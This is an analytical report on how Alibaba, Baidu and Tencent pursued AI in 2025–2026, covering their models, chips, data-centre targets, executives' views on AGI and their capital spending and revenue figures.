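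Other organizations had exhibits at the conference that came closer to that idea. Zhejiang University showed the Qiushi Engine, a research system it had tested on an optics platform. Zhejiang Daily reported that in a little over ten hours the system surveyed the literature, designed a study, analysed the data and went through several rounds of revision. A Hangzhou company presented AI that analyses satellite images in orbit, and it plans to launch its first nine satellites in the first half of 2027. The satellites would process raw data from the physical world, but only to identify objects, which falls far short of learning something no human knows.

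Alibaba therefore had early evidence for half of one of Wu's two conditions. Research on intelligence explosions would suggest that this half comes first.

### Larger models, new chips and 20 gigawatts

Wu named AI models, chips and cloud as the three foundations of machine intelligence and presented a plan for each. Qwen4 was still in training when the conference opened, so Qwen4-Max, which Alibaba released in September, must have followed within days. Alibaba plans to give later versions, including Qwen4.5 and Qwen5, between 5 and 10 trillion parameters, two to four times as many as Qwen3.8-Max. ABC News' *China's Alibaba unveils new powerful chip and ambitious AI model plans* (2026) noted that this would bring Alibaba's models closer in size to the most advanced American ones. The largest open model at the time, Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot, had 2.8 trillion parameters.

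Qwen3.8-Max activates only 95 billion of its 2.4 trillion parameters at a time, about 4 per cent, so it does far less calculation for each token and costs less to run than its total size suggests. Alibaba has also released a smaller open model that the software developer Simon Willison lists as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early preview of the Qwen4 architecture. According to IT168, the new design cuts training costs by nearly 90 per cent. If that saving holds at larger sizes, Alibaba could train a model several times bigger than Qwen3.8-Max without spending more.

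All the parameters still have to fit in the chips' memory. The Zhenwu V900, which T-Head plans to mass-produce from the first quarter of 2027, has 216 gigabytes. At 4 bits per parameter, the most compact format the chip supports, a 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5,000 gigabytes and would need at least 24 chips to store one copy, compared with six for Qwen3.8-Max. This is why Alibaba emphasized the connections between chips as well as the chips themselves. It said the V900 delivers three times the performance of the M890, released in May, and that a single cluster can grow to 500,000 chips.

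Wu called the V900 the "most powerful AI chip in China today", but it was not yet on sale. He expected T-Head's yearly shipments to rise greatly but gave no figure. The M890 was further along, and Alibaba Cloud had begun installing it in quantity that quarter. One system built from M890s was already running a model with more than 2 trillion parameters. Training a model is harder than running one, however, and analysts told the Associated Press that developers in China often rely on Nvidia chips to train their most advanced models.

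Alibaba Cloud planned to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres worldwide by 2032. This is probably its 2025 energy target restated in gigawatts, since both cover all of its data centres and end in the same year. It would be an increase only if Alibaba had less than about 2 gigawatts in 2022. The new target is still an improvement, because outsiders can compare gigawatts with the data centres that Alibaba builds. Alibaba can also count ordinary cloud servers towards it, as well as AI chips.

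Alibaba will be late to this scale by American standards. SpaceX had about 1.4 gigawatts of AI computing in the middle of 2026 and aims for more than 10 in 2027, according to ABC News. Wu told the conference that global shortages of data-centre equipment were limiting how fast Alibaba could expand. Two months later, he told analysts that the company might lower its 20-gigawatt target, the most specific number in the speech.

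### Where Qwen stands

Alibaba claimed in August that Qwen3.8-Max was comparable to Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading public model. In the company's own tests, Qwen3.8-Max beat American models in several kinds of coding and engineering but trailed them in some tests of general reasoning, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Alibaba Unveils Its Largest AI Model Yet As China Closes The Gap* (2026). On Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers, it ranked highest among Chinese models for text but below several of Anthropic's models.

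Independent test results were broadly similar. In August, Artificial Analysis gave Qwen3.8-Max a score of 58, which ranked it fifth in the world and second among models that anyone can download. By the time of the conference, the original version's score had fallen to 40. A finished model does not lose 18 points in seven weeks, so the testers must have changed the scale, and the updated version's score of 45 does not show that Qwen got worse. On the September scale, 李信马 placed the update in the same leading group as the strongest Claude and GPT models and ahead of every other Chinese model, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3.

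The update improved Qwen most at the work Alibaba had trained it for. Qwen had ranked fourth in Arena's contest for front-end programming (building the parts of a website that users see) in August, and IT168 put it first in September. It had trailed in general reasoning, which is closer to what Wu means by AGI. All these rankings are out of date because Alibaba, Anthropic and Moonshot have since released newer models. Qwen's score of 45 cannot be compared with scores on the version of the index that Artificial Analysis introduced in October, so it does not show how close Qwen was to the best models in November.

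Qwen has a stronger position among people who build on other companies' models. By September 2026, Alibaba had released more than 460 open models. Developers had downloaded them over 3 billion times, five times the total Wu announced a year earlier, and had made more than 300,000 variants. Qwen3.8-27B, which runs on a home computer with a good graphics card, became the most popular open model ever on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, and Pinterest's Bill Ready said Qwen cost less than 8 per cent as much as comparable closed models.

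Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's work on the Qwen language models, told the conference that Qwen3.8-Max had increased revenue from real users 8.5 times and token use 12 times over the previous model, 网易 reported. On those figures, each token earned Alibaba nearly 30 per cent less than before. If machine thinking grew 33,000 times and its price kept falling, the market would grow by much less than Wu's number suggests.

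### The people who left

Liu's position was new because Alibaba had lost several of the people who built Qwen. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical leader, announced his departure on social media on 4 March 2026, the day after his team released a set of small Qwen3.5 models that Elon Musk publicly praised. Yu Bowen, who led post-training, left after him. Hui Binyuan, the head of Qwen Code, confirmed that he had left for Meta in January. 鸿辰 (2026) wrote in *人事动荡余波未定，阿里云新战略能兑现吗？* that the departures had almost emptied Qwen's core technical group.

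Alibaba reorganized around the business of selling tokens. In March it formed Alibaba Token Hub, which brought together the teams that develop models, sell access to them and build applications on them. In an internal letter on 8 April, Wu announced a technology committee for the whole group. Zhou Jingren, previously Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer, became its chief AI architect. Li Feifei, a database specialist who shares a name with the Stanford computer scientist, took charge of the cloud's technology. Wu Zeming took charge of the platform that runs finished models for Alibaba's own businesses. 鸿辰 doubted whether a database engineer could judge how models, chips and data centres should work together.

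The new team has kept up the pace of releases, with four Qwen3.8 models or major versions in little more than a month in late summer. But DeepLearning.AI reported that Alibaba built Qwen3.8-Max from Qwen3.5, so the self-improvement experiment still drew on the work of Lin's team. Qwen4, with its new architecture, is a better test of what his successors can do.

Lin gave a reason to doubt the roadmap before he left Alibaba. In ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, he estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much computing power as China. He said OpenAI and others put a huge amount of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, while meeting delivery requirements already used most of his team's. After Lin left, Zhou admitted at a staff meeting that the team was short of resources. A model that designs its own experiments also needs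 chips to run them, and Alibaba has to find those chips while paying customers ask for more computing power than it can supply.

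## 2025 to 2026: Baidu stays with applications

Robin Li of Baidu had long considered applications more important than competing to build the strongest model. He kept that view through 2025 and 2026, while Baidu's spending on computing rose severalfold.

On 11 February 2025 Li appeared at the World Governments Summit in Dubai with the AI minister of the United Arab Emirates. A few weeks earlier DeepSeek's cheap and capable model had made investors wonder whether AI companies were spending too much. Li said that nobody knows when or where an innovation will come, and that a company can only create conditions that favour it (Lim, 2025, *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up*). He welcomed the falling cost of running models but did not think it allowed companies to spend less. While the technology changes so fast, he said, "you just cannot stop investing".

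DeepSeek's success counted against Li's theory that user feedback lets the company with the most users learn fastest. Baidu claimed more than 100 million users for its chatbot by the end of 2023, yet a start-up with far fewer users had built a more widely discussed model. The day after Li spoke, Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 3 per cent. The Information had reported that Apple was struggling to make Baidu's model work on iPhones and was considering other suppliers, particularly Alibaba.

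### "I don't think about AGI a lot"

Campbell interviewed Li for TIME at Baidu World in Beijing in November 2025, and the magazine published the interview in January 2026. Campbell asked about American talk of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. Li agreed that most Americans saw it that way, but said China cared more about applications because it has many factories that need to make goods cheaply and efficiently. He was "not even convinced" that AGI exists, and said that Baidu trained its models to solve problems in its own applications.

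The contrast describes Baidu better than China as a whole, since Eddie Wu had called AGI Alibaba's first goal nine months earlier and had since set out his stages to superintelligence. Li's view does match government policy. In a commentary for People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, he called AI a key driver of "new quality productive forces", an official phrase for growth through technology. In *Baidu founder Robin Li casts AI as the driver*, Jiang connected the commentary with "AI Plus", Beijing's campaign to spread AI through the economy.

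Li had also changed what he meant by AGI. In Paris in 2024, he meant a computer as smart as a human. Now he described one model that is "better than anyone at every aspect", which is closer to superintelligence, so his doubts about it have little bearing on the earlier forecast. He argued that even Einstein could not solve a problem without knowing it existed. This is a good reason to use AI in factories, where the problems are, but a weak argument against AGI, since people could tell a very capable system about a problem or send it to look for one.

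When Campbell asked how AI would surprise society in ten years, Li said it was very hard to imagine, because a year earlier he could not have imagined how powerful AI would look. If one year could surprise him that much, he had little basis for forecasting that human-level AI was more than ten years away. He did not withdraw that forecast, and Campbell did not ask about it.

Li's preference for applications shaped Ernie 5.0, the model Baidu had just unveiled. Baidu trained it to be good at skills its products need, such as following instructions and creative writing. For example, a digital human, an AI-generated presenter who sells goods in live broadcasts, needs a persuasive script. Specializing makes sense for a company that, as Li admitted, probably cannot match what Google and OpenAI invest in training. But he also expected only a few foundation models to survive, and did not explain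 why Ernie would be one of them. Li had also softened towards open models, which he had attacked in 2024. He now said that releasing one brings attention but is not the key to creating value.

### The motor and the factory

At the next Baidu World, on 12 November 2026, Li said many managers were asking why their spending on tokens kept rising when their revenue and profit did not. He answered that they had installed a new motor in an old factory. AI is the new electricity, he said, and the new factory is the "intelligent organisation", a company designed around AI instead of the usual hierarchy. Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”* (2026) has the fullest account of the speech.

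Two months earlier, Wu had used the history of electricity to argue that somebody must build the power stations before the great inventions arrive. Li used the same history to argue that customers must rebuild their companies. Both can be right, since factories needed cheap power as well as a new layout. Both arguments also help sales, and Caixin's *百度李彦宏：企业应围绕AI重新设计组织形态* (2026) attributed Li's emphasis on reorganization to Baidu's push to win users for its agents.

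One of Li's three principles for the redesign is to break down the boundaries between jobs, so that people and agents gather around a task. He expected the remaining jobs to fall into two groups: builders, who create new things, and sellers, who win people's trust. Baidu's example is the unit that makes its digital humans. According to *AI业务收入占比又过半* (2026), an advertorial on Caixin's website with data supplied by Baidu, a new graduate there working with an agent finishes in one day a request that used to take five kinds of specialist at least ten days. The unit's average delivery time fell by 28.8 per cent, which means it delivered work about 1.4 times as fast. That average is a better guide to what reorganization achieves than the graduate's tenfold gain on one request.

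Another principle is to record tacit knowledge, which experienced employees have but have not written down, so that colleagues and agents can reuse it. Li said competitors could not copy or buy such knowledge once it was part of the company. In support, the advertorial cites a study in the Quarterly Journal of Economics of 5,172 customer-service workers. With an AI assistant they solved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained about 30 per cent, apparently because the assistant passed on the methods of the best workers. But these workers kept their old jobs and received a new tool, so the study is evidence that AI can raise output before a company reorganizes its work. Higher output per worker need not mean higher profit.

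The third principle is to design work as a closed loop in which each result improves the next attempt. Li's formula was "measurable + looping = continuous evolution". Baidu's Ernie team used a system called ERNIE Evolve to make Ernie 5.5 Flash run faster on the company's Kunlun P800 chip. Engineers set the goal, marked the code the system could change and kept their usual tests. The system proposed changes, ran experiments and recorded the failures, including one that slowed the model by 14 per cent. The best version generated text about 6.2 times as fast as the starting point and passed every correctness check.

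This resembles Alibaba's experiments with Qwen3.8-Max, but Wu expected countless cycles of feedback to turn a model into superintelligence, while Li expected them to make a company better at its work. Li's version needs no breakthrough in AI, but it needs a reliable way to measure that work. A computer can't score a salesperson's trustworthiness as easily as it can time a model's output, and selling is one of the two broad kinds of job that Li expects to remain.

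The advertorial also cites a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Eighty per cent said AI made them more efficient, but only 37 per cent said it had added to their company's operating profit. Li's theory predicts this gap, but there are other possible causes. About a fifth of respondents, for example, said that running costs, especially tokens, limited how much AI their company used. On stage, Yang Yuanqing, the head of Lenovo, told Li that AI's demand forecasts were only a first draft and that people still made the decisions. Yang's experience supports Li's case, but he is not disinterested, since he is an independent director on Baidu's board.

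Five days after the speech, Li told business leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that most companies had not yet seen meaningful gains from AI. He said the AI bubble "could become a reality" if that did not change (Yicai Global, *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks*, 2026). In November 2024 he had said that the models were ready and that applications would now shine, and the idea of the intelligent organisation is partly an explanation of why applications had not done so.

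### What 37,000 agents can show

Li offered Baidu as early proof. Within a year, the number of agents active daily inside the company rose from about 5,000 to 37,000, and the "effective" tasks they completed each week rose from 84,000 to more than a million. TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li says AI's next phase is the "intelligent organization"* (2026) attributes both figures to Baidu. Staff had also set up 4,300 shared workspaces and collected more than 20,000 reusable skills.

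These numbers measure activity. Each agent completed about 17 tasks a week at the start of the year and 27 at the end, or fewer than four a day. Whether that is a lot depends on the size of a task, but Baidu published the figures without defining a task or an agent. A team could raise the agent count by splitting one agent into five. The figures also leave out how long the tasks would have taken a person, how much time employees spend checking the work, and what the tokens cost.

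In May 2026 Li proposed measuring progress in the AI age by daily active agents instead of token use, according to a Caixin headline. His objection to token use is sound, because tokens measure cost and a wasteful agent uses more of them. But the number of agents doesn't measure how much they produce, just as a company's headcount doesn't measure its output.

Baidu's accounts do not yet show a financial benefit from the agents. In the September quarter of 2026, revenue outside iQiyi rose 1 per cent on the year, while adjusted operating profit from the same businesses fell from 2.2 billion yuan to 1.7 billion. The agents may have helped, since advertising revenue fell by about 3.4 billion yuan over that year, which could hide large savings elsewhere. Still, like the managers Li had described, Baidu had far more AI at work and less profit.

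### Selling applications and selling tokens

Li made his main economic claim in an interview at Baidu World. The interviewer was Xijiajia, a digital human made by Baidu, so no reporter could press him. He accepted that selling tokens currently earns more than selling applications, but called this a passing stage and said applications would one day earn more, which he considered the reasonable arrangement. 李信马's *百度做AI，是“赶晚集”还是长期主义？* (2026) quotes him. Like Wu's roadmap, Li's prediction gives no date.

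He had explained his reasoning to Campbell a year earlier. He described the AI industry as a pyramid, with most of the value in chips, perhaps a tenth as much in models and even less in applications. He called this unhealthy because applications have to create much more value to sustain the investment in the layers beneath them.

That argument is sound for revenue, because a company that buys tokens to run an application has to charge more than the tokens cost or it will eventually close. It does not necessarily hold for profit. If a company sells an application for 100 yuan and spends 60 on tokens and 30 on staff and marketing, it keeps 10. If the tokens cost their seller 30 yuan to produce, the seller keeps 30, which is three times the profit on less revenue. Li's forecast comes true only if competition pushes token prices down towards cost while application companies keep their customers.

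Token prices in China fell steeply in 2024 but have recently risen. The research company IDC estimated that sales of access to models reached 10.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, nearly ten times the figure a year earlier, while token use grew just over fivefold. Revenue per token therefore rose by about 86 per cent. Expensive video models, which brought in a third of the revenue, may explain part of the rise.

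The intelligent organisation also fits badly with Li's forecast. If a company's advantage lies in know-how that nobody can buy, it will want agents built around its own methods and may build them itself. Such a company needs tokens and perhaps tools, but fewer finished applications.

Baidu's *Announcement of the Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Results* (2026) divides its AI revenue into cloud infrastructure, applications and marketing services that use agents and digital humans. The table adds figures for the later quarters, in billions of yuan.

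| Period | Cloud infrastructure | Applications | AI marketing | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14.8 | 9.8 | 2.4 | 27.0 |
| 2025 | 19.8 | 10.2 | 9.8 | 40.0 |
| September quarter 2025 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 |
| June quarter 2026 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 12.5 |
| September quarter 2026 | 8.2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 13.2 |

Applications brought in 36 per cent of Baidu's AI revenue in 2024 and 20 per cent in the September quarter of 2026. Counting the marketing services as applications raises the latest share to 38 per cent, still well below the 50 per cent of 2025. All the growth over the past year came from infrastructure. More than half of infrastructure revenue came from renting out GPUs, Kunlun chips and access to models, according to Eastmoney's *百度Q3电话会：AI云基础设施的投资回收周期正在缩短* (2026), which also reported rising profit margins. Yicai's *百度集团：第三季度收入308亿元，净利润14亿元* (2026) reported that outside customers'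 spending on tokens through Baidu's Qianfan platform grew by 1,159 per cent, though Baidu did not disclose the amount.

Baidu's applications also have fewer regular users than its competitors'. The research company QuestMobile counted 419 million monthly users of ByteDance's chatbot Doubao in September 2026, 158 million for Qwen and 123 million for DeepSeek, 李信马 reported. The average Doubao user opened it 72 times a month, compared with fewer than 20 times for Ernie and Qwen users. Baidu reported 202 million monthly users for its Ernie Assistant in December 2025. A few months earlier it had said that more than 12 million people used the assistant each day, according to Statementdog's *百度 (BIDU) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*. If that daily number had changed little by December, the average user used it on about two days a month.

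Some newer products are growing quickly. Baidu Dazi, an office agent launched in March 2026, has 9.8 million monthly users, up from about 600,000 a quarter earlier, but Tencent says its competing WorkBuddy has more than ten million daily users. Kuku, which grew out of Baidu's document library and online storage, has 50 million monthly users worldwide. In Paris, Li said he was waiting for the first AI application with 100 million daily users, and none of Baidu's applications is close to that number.

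Li rejects the common joke that Baidu starts early and arrives late. He said he expects 90 per cent of attempts to fail and regards failure as an unavoidable part of innovation. Kunlun chips and the Apollo Go taxis, he said, each took more than ten years of persistence. Apollo Go has since become Baidu's best evidence that a difficult application can grow without AGI. It provided 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025, and its total rides more than tripled in a year.

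### Chips, cloud and "personal superintelligence"

Baidu makes its own chips, cloud and models, although a company that believed only in applications could rent them. Its Kunlun M100 chip is on sale, the more powerful M300 is due in 2027, and in January 2026 the company announced plans to list its chip subsidiary separately. In 2027 it also plans to start selling a system that links 1,024 chips and can train a model with 5 trillion parameters. That is about 18 times the size of Ernie 5.5 Flash Preview, which Baidu released at the event where it announced the system, although "Flash" usually marks the smaller, faster member of a model family. The system is largely for other companies that want to train large models.

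Baidu also opened an exchange where customers can compare and buy access to more than 40 models, including DeepSeek, Kimi and its own Ernie. Resellers offer the same model at very different prices, and buyers can't easily tell whether they are getting the real one, so Baidu tests each supplier and keeps a credit record. It will have to persuade buyers that it judges Ernie as strictly as the others. Baidu earns a fee even when customers choose a competitor's model. The exchange handles over 700 billion tokens a day, less than 1 per cent of what WorkBuddy uses. The launch is odd for a company whose founder expects tokens to stop being the better business, unless he expects the change to take a long time.

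By February 2026 Baidu had set up a Personal Super Intelligence Business Group, which combines its document library with online storage. Baidu's results list the group under applications, although its name sounds like a change of mind about AGI. Wang Ying, who runs the group, said that a model's ability only sets the lower limit of a product's quality, and that a product gains its edge by finishing the task well at low cost. The group's products follow Li's philosophy and have little to do with Wu's ASI.

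Spending is the more serious complication. Baidu's capital expenditure rose from 8.1 billion yuan in 2024 to 12.1 billion in 2025. In the June quarter of 2026 it was 11.4 billion, about three times the figure a year earlier, according to iTiger's *Baidu's AI Segment Generates 12.5 Billion Yuan in Q2 Revenue*. KrASIA's *Baidu's AI revenue share holds at 50%* (2026) put the quarter's revenue at 31.3 billion, so capital expenditure was 36 per cent of revenue. Alibaba spent six times as much that quarter on about nine times the revenue, so Baidu was investing more heavily for its size.

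In the September quarter of 2025, Baidu wrote down its long-lived assets by 16.2 billion yuan, more than its capex for the whole year. It told analysts that faster investment in AI computing had left older assets too inefficient to keep. The write-down raised later reported profits, because assets with a lower book value incur less depreciation. In the next quarter, adjusted operating profit outside iQiyi rose by 0.6 billion yuan, and lower depreciation and amortization accounted for about three quarters of the increase.

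Baidu's free cash flow in 2025 was minus 15.1 billion yuan. In September 2026 it still had 276.6 billion yuan in cash and investments, including stakes in other companies, so it could afford to spend more. Managers said in November that they would invest only where demand and returns were clear and would not blindly chase foundation models, according to DoNews' *百度：资本支出将严格聚焦于AI能力，AI云收入增速将保持在80%以上*. They expected new investment to speed up in 2027, within limits set by customer demand and how quickly cash came back. Contracts give Baidu some protection, since its three largest GPU customers all signed for several years when they renewed in 2026, one of them for six times as long as before.

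This spending is consistent with Li's doubts about AGI, since Baidu buys machines to rent to customers and its managers give no other reason. The spending also means that his applications-first strategy now describes how Baidu trains its models better than where its growth comes from.

### The next ten years

Li does not appear to have given a date for AGI since May 2024, but his remarks in November 2026 still suggest that he expects slow change. He hoped that in ten years AI would be adding two or three percentage points to annual GDP growth. That would be a great economic success, but in Paris he had imagined AGI giving a country the size of France the productivity of eight billion people, roughly 120 times its population. Three extra points of growth a year would take about 160 years to produce a gain that large. Either Li does not expect the AGI he described in Paris by 2036, or he expects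 its effects to spread very slowly.

Li also said that robots were about where driverless cars had been in 2016. Apollo Go took about ten years from then to run commercial driverless taxis in Dubai and Abu Dhabi. If robots need as long, they will reach a similar point around 2036, which fits his earlier standard of an AI Worker that can do both physical and mental work. Wang Xingxing, founder of the robot maker Unitree, was more hopeful on the same panel in Shenzhen, saying that the breakthrough that would let robots handle unfamiliar work was coming soon.

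Li said his greatest fear was that AI would take many people's jobs before new demand appeared, leaving them with no money to spend. He considered this a greater risk than losing control of AI. He expected new demand to come from health and happiness, but the intelligent organisation he was recommending to companies starts with one new graduate doing the work of five specialists.

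## 2025 to 2026: Tencent keeps its long horizon and multiplies its spending

In March 2025 Tencent told investors that its capital expenditure for the year would be a low-teens percentage of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 39 per cent. Over those eighteen months Tencent's leaders still described AI as a long race, as they had in 2023 and 2024, but they no longer sounded relaxed about Tencent's place in it. None of them appears to have given a date for AGI.

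### Borrowed models and a modest budget

Pony Ma presented Tencent's 2025 plan on 19 March, less than a month after Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan. Tencent would use both its own Hunyuan models and other companies' open models, which Ma called a "dual-core" strategy. Bloomberg's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025) quotes him comparing the strategy with Tencent's games business, which publishes both titles it develops and titles it licenses. Tencent had already put DeepSeek's models into WeChat search and its chatbot Yuanbao, which briefly became China's most downloaded free iPhone app.

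The comparison is imperfect because a publisher that licenses a game can usually keep it from its competitors, while anyone could download DeepSeek's model. The model improved Yuanbao but didn't distinguish it from other chatbots, and Yuanbao gained users while staying far behind ByteDance's Doubao.

Tencent spent less than even its modest budget. Its 2025 revenue was 751.8 billion yuan, so a share of 11 to 13 per cent would have meant capex of 83 to 98 billion. It spent about 79 billion, or 10.5 per cent. Capex was lowest in the September quarter, at 13.0 billion, over 20 per cent less than a year earlier. According to Tiger Brokers' *Tencent Posts Strong Profit, Revenue Growth on Game Demand, AI Push*, the Chinese authorities had raised security concerns about Nvidia's H20 chip and urged technology companies to stop using it.

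That November, Martin Lau told analysts that Tencent had enough GPUs for itself but that the chip shortage was holding back its cloud business, TMTPost reported. In March 2026, he said that capex had fallen short of the company's own expectations because it could not buy enough advanced chips, and that it had spent heavily on share buybacks for the same reason. If chips became available in 2026, Tencent would buy back fewer shares and build more, according to ifeng.

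Lau's explanation is credible but accounts for only part of the increase. Tencent spent 4 to 19 billion yuan less in 2025 than it had guided in March of that year, and it is on course to spend about 250 billion in 2026. Even with every chip it had budgeted for, it would have spent less than 100 billion in 2025. The guidance may already have allowed for scarce chips, so Tencent may have wanted to spend more than it budgeted. Still, most of the increase looks like a new plan rather than delayed spending.

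### A slow company and a leaking ship

Ma told Tencent's annual staff meeting in January 2026 that the company had moved slowly. Two years earlier, he had told the same meeting that Tencent was "not too behind". He praised Alibaba for connecting Qwen to its shopping and other services, though he doubted that everyone would want an all-in-one assistant. He also criticized ByteDance's attempt to build Doubao into phones, where it recorded and uploaded what was on the screen, which he called "extremely unsafe and irresponsible".

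But Ma defended WeChat's slow pace. The app would not have one central entrance for AI, and users would decide where and when AI became active. Zheng (2026), in *Tencent's Ma Praises Alibaba's Qwen Integration*, also reports Ma's view that WeChat should develop in its own way and not rush to copy others. Allen Zhang, who led the team that created WeChat, said that because the app had so many users, it was never too late to invest in AI, but that the investment had to be long-term.

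Tencent moved more hastily with Yuanbao. From 1 February it gave away a billion yuan in random cash gifts through the chatbot, repeating the New Year promotion that had helped WeChat's payment service catch up with Alipay in 2015. Yuanbao reached 50 million daily users on 16 February, the day Doubao passed 100 million, and then lost many of them. By September it had 37 million monthly users, a quarter fewer than in June. Lau admitted in November that spending on Yuanbao had not met expectations and that Tencent had cut it. Xiaowei, the assistant Tencent had been testing inside WeChat since June, reached 30 million daily users before its general release. This suggests Ma was right about WeChat, where Tencent could wait because it already had the users.

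His record on models is worse. On 13 May 2026 a shareholder asked whether Tencent lagged in AI. Ma replied that a year earlier the company thought it had boarded the ship, then found that "the ship was leaking". He said Tencent was now standing on the ship but could not yet sit down, and he hoped the ship would go faster. He also credited a reorganized research team with rebuilding the AI infrastructure and producing the Hy3 preview model. Zhang gives the full answer in *Tencent’s First-Quarter Profit Jumps 21% as Capex Tops USD4.4 Billion*.

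Lau described the repairs on that day's earnings call. He said Tencent had overhauled its model team around newly hired researchers and, in February, rebuilt pre-training and reinforcement learning "from the ground up". Pre-training teaches a model from a mass of text, and reinforcement learning then rewards it for good results. Tencent had also stopped chasing public benchmarks and begun judging models by recent exams, human testers and feedback from its own products. Lau said Hy3 preview was meant partly to reduce the risk of moving to larger models (transcript of Tencent's *TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026).

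These accounts weaken Ma's 2023 light-bulb argument that solid groundwork mattered more than being a month early, because Tencent took its time and still had to redo much of that groundwork in 2026.

### Tong and Yao on AGI

Two senior people at Tencent gave differing views of AGI in the first half of 2026. Dowson Tong, who runs the cloud business, said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January that people tend to think of AI as "one big super system" and call it AGI, but that "there are many different types of models that serve different purposes". Customers want a choice, so Tencent Cloud offers tools that work with any company's model. Tencent Cloud (2026) published the remarks as a press release.

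TMTPost's *Tencent Executive Says AI Development Should Go Beyond AGI* (2026) presented this as a statement about the direction the whole field should take. In the words it quoted, Tong only objected to picturing AI as a single system. He did not say whether such a system was possible or when it might arrive. The objection suits Tencent's business, because the company sells access to its competitors' models as well as its own.

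Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist, heads the Hunyuan language models and the infrastructure for training them, and reports to Lau. On 5 June 2026, at a Tencent Cloud conference in Beijing, Tong asked him what mattered most in the "second half" of AI, Yao's name for a period in which methods are mature and the difficulty is choosing good problems. Yao answered that it was "establishing a long-term, AGI-based organization in China". The quotation comes from a machine translation in Sinica's *In the Second Half of Tencent’s AI Journey* (2026), so the wording may be a little off, but the description that followed is clear. The organization would balance solid basic training of models, useful products, and research into new approaches, which he thought China did too little of.

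Tong later asked whether Tencent was really slow. Yao said the answer depended on whether AI is a short or a long game, and on whether one line of development would win everything. People in Silicon Valley were anxious that everyone would be out of work in a year or two, he said, but Tencent judged AI "a long-term game" that had barely begun, much like the personal computer in the 1970s. He also expected development to be more varied, with room for robots, models that handle images and sound, and products nobody had yet built.

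Tong agreed that AI was a marathon. He and Yao both used the word "diversified" or something close to it, but Tong meant many models, each chosen for a purpose, while Yao meant many uses. Yao thought the great advance of recent years was a general method, "a universal hammer that can strike any nail". He said that a developer who wants only a coding agent still has to train it on conversation, search and reasoning, because skills learned in one area improve the others. Tencent had seen this itself when work on Yuanbao gave Hunyuan chat and search abilities that also helped WorkBuddy. If Yao is right, a good general model will beat many of the specialized models Tong wanted, and Tencent has a strong reason to build one.

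Tencent can work with both views, because its cloud business can sell several models while its laboratory tries to build one that replaces them. But an observer could conclude that Tencent has no interest in AGI or that its laboratory exists to build it, depending on whether they take Tong's remark or Yao's as the company's position.

Yao's "long game", like Lau's in 2023, is not a forecast that AGI is far off. He neither defined AGI nor dated it, and the personal computers of the 1970s already worked, though people took decades to find out what to do with them. His own forecasts have been too slow. In July 2022, when he first got a language model to answer a question by consulting Wikipedia over several steps, he thought the technique would change things in five or ten years, but it took less time. He also said he "still didn't think big enough" in his early estimates of what such agents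 might be worth.

### "A matter of life and death"

At their yearly talk with staff on 11 November 2026, Tencent's 28th birthday, its top executives said that a company that did not invest in AI would be overturned, and called this a question of life and death. According to notes that Tencent published five days later and DoNews reprinted, they warned that the disruption had already begun and that people in profitable businesses could not be complacent. They said core businesses should keep about half their people and move the other half to new projects. After rumours of mass layoffs, Tencent's head of public relations said the 50 per cent figure was an illustration, not a target for job cuts.

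The executives still believed AI was at an early stage. They compared its applications to those of electricity when people used it only for lighting, as Eddie Wu had in September. But the lesson they drew about timing had changed since 2023. According to the 2026 notes, those who fell behind in the industrial revolution took a beating, and a company that doesn't invest now may later have no chance to take part at all.

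A long race could have an entrance that closes early if chips, researchers and users became hard to get later on. The executives mentioned soaring prices but did not explain why the entrance would close. Tencent's own history is evidence against this, since it rebuilt its model team in 2026 and by its own account reached China's first rank within the year.

The notes also list three principles that Tencent wants its AI to follow: it must benefit people and society, remain under human control, and strengthen human creativity. The executives added that AI can be safe only if the world has many different AIs. They didn't say how variety would make AI safer, or how Tencent would keep control of a system more capable than its staff.

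### Where the cash went

The table gives Tencent's revenue, capex and net cash at the end of the quarter (cash and similar holdings minus debt), in billions of yuan.

| Quarter ending | Revenue | Capex | Capex as share of revenue | Net cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 192.9 | 13.0 | 7% | 102.4 |
| December 2025 | 194.4 | about 19.5 | 10% | about 107 |
| March 2026 | 196.5 | 31.9 | 16% | 146.9 |
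| June 2026 | 204.8 | 52.8 | 26% | 58.2 |
| September 2026 | 207.3 | 81.4 | 39% | −13.7 |

The September 2026 figure was 527 per cent higher than a year earlier. Tencent spent 166.2 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, up 179 per cent and more than twice its 2025 total, according to its results announcement.

Tencent's free cash flow was minus 69.1 billion yuan in the September quarter alone. Operations brought in 2.6 billion, while Tencent paid 65.1 billion for capex, 4.6 billion for media content such as films and series, and 2.0 billion for leases (郑, 2026, *资本开支814亿、同比增527%*). Free cash flow was plus 56.7 billion in the March quarter and minus 13.8 billion in the June quarter, so the nine-month total was about minus 26 billion.

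The 2.6 billion is low because Tencent paid in advance for computing power. A company with 68 billion in adjusted operating profit normally collects far more cash. Without the advance payments, free cash flow would have been a positive 16.9 billion, which puts those payments at 86 billion yuan, more than the quarter's entire capex. Tencent said it needed the computing power to upgrade its Hy models, run WorkBuddy, add AI to its products and serve cloud customers.

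Tencent counts the prepayments under operations, not capex, which suggests that they are largely for capacity it will rent rather than machines it will own. Together with the capex payments, they come to about 151 billion yuan in one quarter, nearly 75% of revenue. The capex figure alone therefore understates how much Tencent committed to AI.

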